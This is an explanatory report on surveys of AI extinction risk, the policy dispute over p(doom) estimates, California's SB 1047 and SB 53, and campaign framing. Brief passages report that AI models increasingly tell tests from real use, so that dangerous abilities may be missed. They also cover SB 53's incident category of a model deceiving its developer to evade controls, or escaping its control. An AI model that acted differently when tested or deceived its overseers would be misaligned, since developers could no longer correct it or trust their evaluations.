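The April poll comes closest to showing whether people's probability estimates affect the policies they want. In it, 51% of respondents supported a pause in some AI research and 25% opposed one. Support was higher among people who thought extinction within fifty years more likely, but also among those who worried more and expected more harm from AI in general. Fear of AI could therefore explain both the higher estimates and the support for a pause, in which case changing someone's estimate might not change their position on a pause.

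### Three averages from the same answers

The mode is the commonest answer in a set. A mean of 26%, a median of 15% and a mode of 1% can all describe the same population, as 20 invented answers show:

| Estimated chance of extinction | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 1% | 4 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 15% | 2 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 30% | 1 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 60% | 1 |
| 70% | 1 |
| 90% | 1 |

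The most common answer (the mode) is 1%. The median is 15%, because the tenth and eleventh of the 20 answers, in order, are both 15%. The answers add up to 519 points, so the mean is just under 26%.

Six people answered 50% or more, and they account for 370 of the 519 points. The six who answered 0% or 1% account for only four. If all six had answered 0%, the mean would have been just a fifth of a percentage point lower and the median would have been the same. People who think the risk is negligible therefore have far less influence on the mean than people who think extinction is probable. Some of the 50% answers may not be estimates, since people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea.

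Which average to use depends on the purpose. An official who gives every citizen's estimate equal weight in an expected-loss calculation would use the mean. A politician who wants to know whether most people put the risk above a given level would use the median. A campaigner preparing to speak to strangers would want to know the mode, because many listeners will start with an estimate close to zero.

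The choice between median and mean also matters when comparing the public with experts. AI researchers' median estimate for the next hundred years was 5%, and their mean was 14.4%. The public's median was three times the researchers', but its mean was less than twice theirs. Comparing the public's mean with the researchers' median gives a fivefold gap, but mixing the two measures makes the comparison useless. Even a fair comparison is only approximate, because the researchers' question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

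### How the format changes the answer

The public's 15% is also less reliable than it looks. In a survey linked to the forecasting tournament, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, slightly below the AI experts' 3%. The organisers also tried a different format with college graduates. The median for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% among people who gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million among those who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds. Grace and colleagues report an almost millionfold gap for extinction from AI too.

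Neither format measures what people actually believe. Someone who has to type a percentage may treat 1% as the smallest acceptable answer, while someone who has just read the odds of a freak accident may give odds of a similar size. Most people have probably never formed a numerical estimate, so they make one up on the spot using cues in the question.

Descriptions of AI may have a similar effect. In early 2023, pollsters at Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Two months later, Elsey and Moss left out that description and offered more answer options, and 48% expected more good than harm.

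A question that names no dangers avoids some of these problems, though it measures which dangers come to mind rather than how probable people think they are. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has repeatedly asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. The share whose list included AI, robots or computers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round.

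With about 300 people per round, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points at 7% and five at 24%. The overall rise is much too large to be chance, but the step from 12% to 15% could easily be. The observatory calls its method rough and says that some participants don't take every question seriously. It puts little weight on the 24% itself and more on the trend. Naming AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction also doesn't mean that a person thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, because someone who considers extinction almost impossible can still list three ways it might happen.

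In the summer of 2024, a larger British study, *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), asked 1,452 adults almost the same question and weighted the results to match the population. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, far fewer than would name climate change or nuclear weapons.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 |
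|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

YouGov's respondents could pick up to three causes but chose about two on average, whereas nearly everyone in the British study named three. Most causes should therefore have lower percentages in YouGov's column, and several do, but AI's is nearly twice as high. The nuclear figure is also higher, but some people in the unprompted study had written only "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. They suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list and then find it plausible. Alternatively, people may think of it but fear looking silly until a pollster shows that it is an acceptable answer.

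A little evidence suggests that people are reluctant to tell pollsters they think extinction from AI is likely. In their April 2023 poll of Americans, Elsey and Moss also asked respondents to guess what percentage of others thought it at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said so themselves. Respondents may have been attributing to others a view they were embarrassed to admit, but they may also have guessed badly.

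These results fit both theories, which at first seemed to conflict. Many people express alarm once a pollster mentions the end of humanity, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on vivid dangers would predict, but few raise it themselves, as Jonathan Wiener's work on rare catastrophes would predict. The observatory's series suggests that this neglect is shrinking, and so that a lack of past cases doesn't make people ignore a danger permanently.

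AI researchers show the same pattern. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will pursue human aims and stay under human direction. Together with answers about advanced AI and human disempowerment, these two categories total at most 10.4%.

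Karanam concludes that the researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, and the results support that. The headline goes too far in claiming that they are not concerned about it, because the University College London survey can't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who gives it a 5% chance may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities, and more than a third of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, though their survey can't show how often those researchers think about such outcomes.

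### Where the public is less worried than experts

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, and it published a comparison of their views in 2025. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of the experts. About half of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. The two groups differed little on some specific harms. For example, 70% of the experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

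The contrast is even sharper in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a round in April and May 2026, reports that the public was again less hopeful than the experts about AI's overall effect. A few weeks later, the panel's public members gave a much lower probability than the experts did to an AI event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

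| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the US over 20 years, Pew | 56% | 17% |
| Positive effect on the US over 20 years, Forecasting Research Institute | 57.5% | 42% |
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 35% |
| Human extinction from AI, median in 2023 | 5% within 100 years | 15% by 2100 |

The two public figures for a positive effect differ so much partly because the panel's public members were unusually engaged and had taken part in earlier research. Weighting their responses to match the population can correct for differences in age or income, but not for an interest in forecasting.

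The public also expects AI to develop more slowly than experts do. Asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040, while the public's estimates hardly changed. People who doubt that AI will become very powerful have less reason to expect a major accident, but they may still dislike what AI is doing to jobs, friendships or schoolwork.

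Many people may express the same general unease about AI whatever the size of the disaster, which would explain the public's high estimates of extinction. Estimates from experts on the panel fall steeply as the disaster gets bigger, from 62% for an event with 50 deaths by 2050 to between 1% and 5% for one that kills a tenth of humanity. The public's estimates fall much less, from 35% for the small event to 15% for the death of everyone. This comparison is only rough, because the public figures come from different samples, three years apart, and extend to different dates. A public estimate for the larger catastrophe would have been a better test, but the institute did not publish one in 2026.

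The public expects less good from AI than experts do and, in the 2023 poll, put a higher percentage on extinction. But it also expects slower progress and fewer serious accidents. A high estimate of extinction risk doesn't mean that people worry about AI often. In the June 2023 poll that produced the 15% median, 68% of Americans worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

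## The dispute over using probability estimates in policy, 2024 to 2026

AI experts and superforecasters ended the 2022 forecasting tournament with very different estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that governments should not base decisions on such numbers. They objected to restricting people's freedom based on an estimate that nobody could justify, but they did not object to forecasting in general or deny that AI could kill everyone. California's legislators were then trying to write a law to prevent AI catastrophes, and the law they eventually passed contains no probability.

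### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority of its own. They say that if two professors announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence. They think a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a model or their own judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases involving other drivers. The estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers they use, and they can accept that variation. Choosing comparable cases is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents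 that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Even thousands of past cases may not be enough for a reliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a curve that researchers had fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years. But the largest attack in the data killed millions of times fewer people than extinction would, and a very slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times lower.

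With a good model, researchers can estimate the probability of an event that has few or no precedents, as they do for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI by assuming that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and note that it does not address loss of control.

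Another weakness of p(doom) estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps is that they can be too low if passing one step makes passing the next more likely. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies out to 1.6%. As titotal explains, the stages were probably not independent, because a candidate strong enough to survive one stage is more likely to survive the next.

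The remaining basis for these estimates is judgement. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the sort of speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer. Modesty can also distort judgement. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might put the chance of the Yellowstone supervolcano erupting within 50 years at 5%, because a lower figure would sound overconfident. According to titotal, the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower.

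### Whether a good record is enough

Forecasters who can't explain an estimate might still ask people to trust it because their earlier forecasts were accurate. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two objections is that skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another. An excellent record on elections would not make someone's prediction of an alien landing believable, and extinction from AI is also unlike anything forecasters have practised on.

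The other objection is that a habit of overestimating rare events is hard to detect from a forecaster's ordinary track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and a second, G, who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. An examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing F score better than G.

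The totals are this large partly because F and G answer different sets of questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. A test made up entirely of very rare events could be much shorter. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% had been right every time, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing no events. Researchers could therefore detect the habit if they looked for it. They would still have to assume that someone who is accurate about other rare events is accurate about AI, so the first objection is the stronger one.

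Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. Scoring rules may also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, which several forecasting projects use, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a person who is unsure has a reason to answer high. For example, someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million should report about 5%. This effect is not really a bias, because 5% is the average of the two possibilities, which is what an expected-loss calculation needs.

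### Reasons that citizens can contest

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must explain the probability estimates behind its policies, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Companies and researchers who benefit from such models would be worse off, and officials could justify the ban to them only with a probability estimate that the forecaster has no way to derive.

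This argument would hold even if the forecasters were right, and it is the hardest part of the essay to answer. It is strongest against bans and weaker against research spending, which restricts freedom much less. It can also be used against letting companies continue, because a citizen who would die in a catastrophe could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is small enough to allow it.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The White House took much the same position in 2016. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk.

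### The replies

A reader who commented under the essay objected to that last claim. The reader was willing to accept that the forecasts were unreliable, but asked how anyone could then be confident that restrictions were unnecessary or harmful. Governments, the reader thought, should check whether a policy does good if the risk is high as well as if it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that whoever wants to restrict freedom must carry the burden of proof. This partly answers the objection, but it can't show that the risk is small.

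Another reader pointed out that p(doom) combines the danger with the response to it. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody intervened, and then ask what deflecting one would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them. A forecaster may also give a low figure because they expect governments to act, and an official who took that figure as a reason not to act would make the forecast wrong.

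Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defended the use of probability estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. She pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor made such claims themselves when they said that restrictions would increase the risk and that good policies suit a range of estimates. She asked how large the increase would be and what range they meant.

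She also thought numbers help people see why they disagree. In her example, one person puts the existential risk at one in a million and another at 10%. AI then enables a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only from 10% to 10.2%.

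The first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. The inconsistency helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that the risk was negligible but that a big attack would be worrying.

Her main example of a useful forecast is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade before 2023. Their combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for forecasting wars, which have precedents and let forecasters check their predictions within months. It doesn't do much to support forecasts of extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor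 had already accepted that forecasting works in geopolitics.

Hickman's questions lead to a more general reply, that a government which declines to estimate a risk still acts as if it had an estimate. On the US figures used earlier, the death of every American would be a loss of about $4.8 quadrillion. Suppose that a measure costs $10 billion and would remove 1% of the risk. It is worth buying if the risk is above

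$10 billion ÷ (0.01 × $4.8 quadrillion) ≈ 0.02%

Officials who accept those figures and still refuse are behaving as if the risk were below about one in 5,000. But other officials may refuse because they doubt that the measure would remove as much as 1% of the risk. If it would remove only 0.01%, the break-even risk rises to 2%. A refusal therefore implies a limit only on the risk multiplied by the measure's effectiveness. Officials may also refuse because they think the evidence is too poor to justify using their powers, as a jury may acquit a defendant it suspects is guilty. The reply is right that governments can't avoid taking a gamble, but nobody can infer a p(doom) from their decisions.

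### Belief and plausibility

In May 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a proposal to replace the single probability estimate with several numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) separates randomness from ignorance, using the example of a six-sided die with only three faces visible. One visible face has a star, the other two are blank, and the three hidden faces could have anything on them.

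Suppose three of a die's six faces are visible and one of those three has a star. One face in six is then known to have a star, and as many as four might. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in rolling a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between the two measures ignorance, which is not shown by the single estimate of one in three that someone might give from the visible faces.

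For AI, he would describe an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the ordinary probability is C ÷ (C + N). A single p(doom) can hide very different views. In a study that followed the forecasting tournament, a group of sceptics put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and a group of worried participants put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both could have the same Belief:

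| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

On these figures, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptics would think they had a good deal of evidence against it, while the worried group would think almost nothing was known either way. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. The participants' explanations suggest that they did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe, since the worried group gave weight to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one.

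His method can also combine several experts. Take two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and assume that each treats the remainder as evidence against it, with no ignorance at all. Multiplying their views gives three totals:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

Analysts disagree about what to do with the conflict. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule throws it out and scales up what is left, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Other assumptions about the same two experts give other answers:

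| Assumption about the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is all ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is all evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The remainder is all evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
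| 30% reliable, and both judged the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The last row matters most for AI because Yager's and Dempster's rules assume that each expert has independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same papers. Logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average, avoids counting this shared evidence twice.

The method still involves guesswork, since it can turn estimates of "15%" and "20%" into a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on the rule used. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. An event can also have high Plausibility merely because there is little direct evidence against it, as with an alien landing. Lohn expects that the large Plausibility figures for AI might motivate more aggressive policy, but officials would still have to decide whether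 the 3% or the 32% matters more.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. He wants officials to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would come closer than any percentage to what Narayanan and Kapoor demand, because citizens can examine evidence and argue about it.

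### The evidence dilemma

Governments also have to decide when to act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley. They explain that AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

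Narayanan and Kapoor concede much the same point at the start of their essay. Both worked on the 2026 edition, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser, though neither necessarily agrees with all of it. The new edition uses forecasts more than the first did, including work by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its stated purpose is to let institutions respond to risks in proportion to their "severity and likelihood", but it recommends no particular policy.

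Under the dilemma, the choice between acting and waiting depends on both the probability of disaster and the chance that a warning arrives in time. Suppose that acting costs 10 units and fully prevents a disaster that would cost 1,000. If a government that waits has a 90% chance of seeing clear evidence before it is too late, waiting costs less on average when the risk of disaster is below about 9%. That threshold falls to 2% if the chance of a timely warning is 50%, and to 1% if there is no chance of one. People who agree on p(doom) can therefore disagree about waiting because they differ on whether smaller accidents will come first.

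Warnings may not be clear, according to Bengio and colleagues, because AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In July 2026 a new United Nations scientific panel described the dilemma in almost the same terms, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so its agreement is not entirely independent.

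### California's first attempt

California faced this choice in 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training such a model and be able to switch it off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill also required them to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

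The bill split the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists Elon Musk, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety as supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi as opponents. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li also criticised it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

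The disaster was "hypothetical" in the sense that it had not happened, but the word left open whether it was unlikely. SB 1047 did not give a probability either. The bill aimed to prevent "unreasonable" risks of critical harm, which it defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. American courts often decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the probability and size of the harm. A court applying the bill might therefore eventually have had to consider how likely a catastrophe was, even though the legislature had not had to.

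Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote of "real threats" and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not call the danger improbable or distant. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and he thought that covering only large and expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. He would accept only a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

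Such an analysis would show how fast AI is improving. That would help estimate when dangerous systems might arrive, but would help much less in estimating how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Newsom was asking for something like the milestone forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor accept, not for a better p(doom). In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and called it absurd to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis.

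### A law about the size of the harm

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report prioritized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener turned these recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

Legislators knew how uncertain the subject was. Before the final votes, they received the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which mentions the technological singularity and the 2023 extinction statement. It calls loss of control and large-scale malicious use "more speculative" than harms such as deepfakes, and quotes the first edition of the international report on the evidence dilemma. The committee's staff used this uncertainty to explain why the state might require companies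 to disclose more, whereas officials had often treated it as a reason to leave the subject alone.

The legislature had made the bill even milder through amendments that dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.

| | SB 1047 (2024 bill) | SB 53 (2025 law) |
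|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Wording on likelihood | "Unreasonable" risk | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for large developers |
| Main duty | Prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents |

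California's SB 53 also limits how the harm can occur, according to the full text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

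The deaths of 51 people would qualify, as would human extinction. Setting the threshold this low avoids much of the argument about probability. The 2026 expert panel considered an event on roughly this scale far more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity. A legislator who considers extinction a fantasy can still vote for a law that covers smaller accidents and attacks.

Most duties under California's SB 53 don't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Computing power and revenue determine who must comply. Large developers have to explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they set the thresholds themselves and don't have to estimate a probability. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their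 internal use of models. The state can't use any of these documents to block a release.

The law refers to probability at a few points, always in words rather than numbers. The legislature's opening findings call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this is not an enforceable duty. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that finds this must judge whether a catastrophe has become more likely, even though nobody has been hurt and the law gives no baseline probability.

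The word "material" in SB 53's main definition may cause the most trouble. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The expected toll is 100, twice the law's threshold, but by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. In a 1988 case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Such a risk could count if courts read SB 53 the same way, but it would not if they decide that a risk must first be reasonably likely.

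New York's RAISE Act, a bill from the same period, set a stricter standard for likelihood. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, a 5% chance of extinction would not meet that standard.

SB 53 should also produce some of the evidence whose absence caused the dispute. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and another state department must advise each year on whether the law still covers the right models and developers. The summaries would give forecasters past cases to count, at least for smaller disasters.

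## How advocacy groups framed the risk, and tests of what persuades, 2023 to 2026

California's legislators put no probability in their law, and most campaigners against superintelligence have also avoided giving one. They cite experts' fears, demand proof of safety, or talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The main exception is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders tell the public that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Researchers have tested several of these approaches, mostly on Americans. Extinction warnings make people slightly more worried about extinction and don't consistently reduce their concern about present harms. But people say warnings about jobs and children would be more likely to make them act. None of the researchers designed a test to vary the probability and then measure which policies people supported.

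### How campaigners talk about probability

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, an outcome Yudkowsky had already refused to call a "remote chance" in 2023. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

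The book's title concerns only one of the two probabilities that make up p(doom), the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares put that chance close to 100%. The other probability, that superintelligence arrives at all, depends partly on what governments do. For a politician who accepts their estimate, the case for a halt is not a Pascal's mugging. But the argument offers little to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 10%. That person might dismiss the book as an exaggeration, even though they could still have good reason, on Charles Jones's model, to spend heavily on safety.

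The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement requires less agreement. Its preamble lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, but gives no probability for any of them. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so disagreement among experts would keep the prohibition in place. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat the same disagreement as a reason not to restrict developers. Both sides can accept that the probability is unknown and still disagree about who has the burden of proof.

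The campaign group ControlAI relies on the authority of experts. The headline on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, is that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", a stronger claim than the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement made. Further down, ControlAI writes that superintelligence "could" cause human extinction and that no method exists to control it. This wording is more cautious than MIRI's "everyone dies", but it also gives no probability. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, wants governments to act before there is more evidence and, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urged them not to wait for "another warning shot".

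Other campaigners think extinction is the wrong place to start. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend leading with concerns about jobs and children, and hope that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risks. Local opponents of data centres usually talk about electricity bills, water and noise, concerns that people can share without having an opinion on superintelligence.

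| Campaign | Claim about likelihood | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | A worldwide halt |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | None, developers must show that it is safe | A ban until experts and the public agree |
| ControlAI | "Could" cause extinction, according to top experts | Binding regulation at first, then a ban |
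| Campaigns on jobs and children | None needed | Testing, audits and liability |

### ControlAI in the British parliament

ControlAI's British campaign is the best-documented attempt to persuade legislators directly. Its staff brief politicians one at a time, then ask each to support a short public statement. García Martínez, who runs this work, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. About three-quarters were for members of the House of Commons or House of Lords and their staff, and most of the rest were for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

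When García Martínez first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians had signed it by February 2026.

The wording may have made the statement easier for politicians to sign than it sounds. "Extinction" appears only in the first sentence, which reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for making the risk a global priority. A politician can endorse that sentence without thinking extinction likely, because it accurately reports what other people have said. The signatories themselves predict that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

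According to García Martínez, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing her to colleagues, and each new signature took less work. This is consistent with politicians having been afraid of standing alone, like the people in the smoke experiment. But she also credits other causes, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, so we can't tell from her account how much the briefings alone achieved.

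She learned to suggest actions to politicians as well as warn them about the risk. One politician stopped her halfway through a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem. ControlAI drafted a complete bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*. The tactic fits John Kingdon's view that a problem rarely gets far in politics without a workable proposal.

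*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, about 6% of the members of the two houses. Of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. This rate is impressive, but it applies only to people who had agreed to a meeting, and no comparison group heard a different message.

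lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others, including these three:

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time | Per year | Staff working on parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 |

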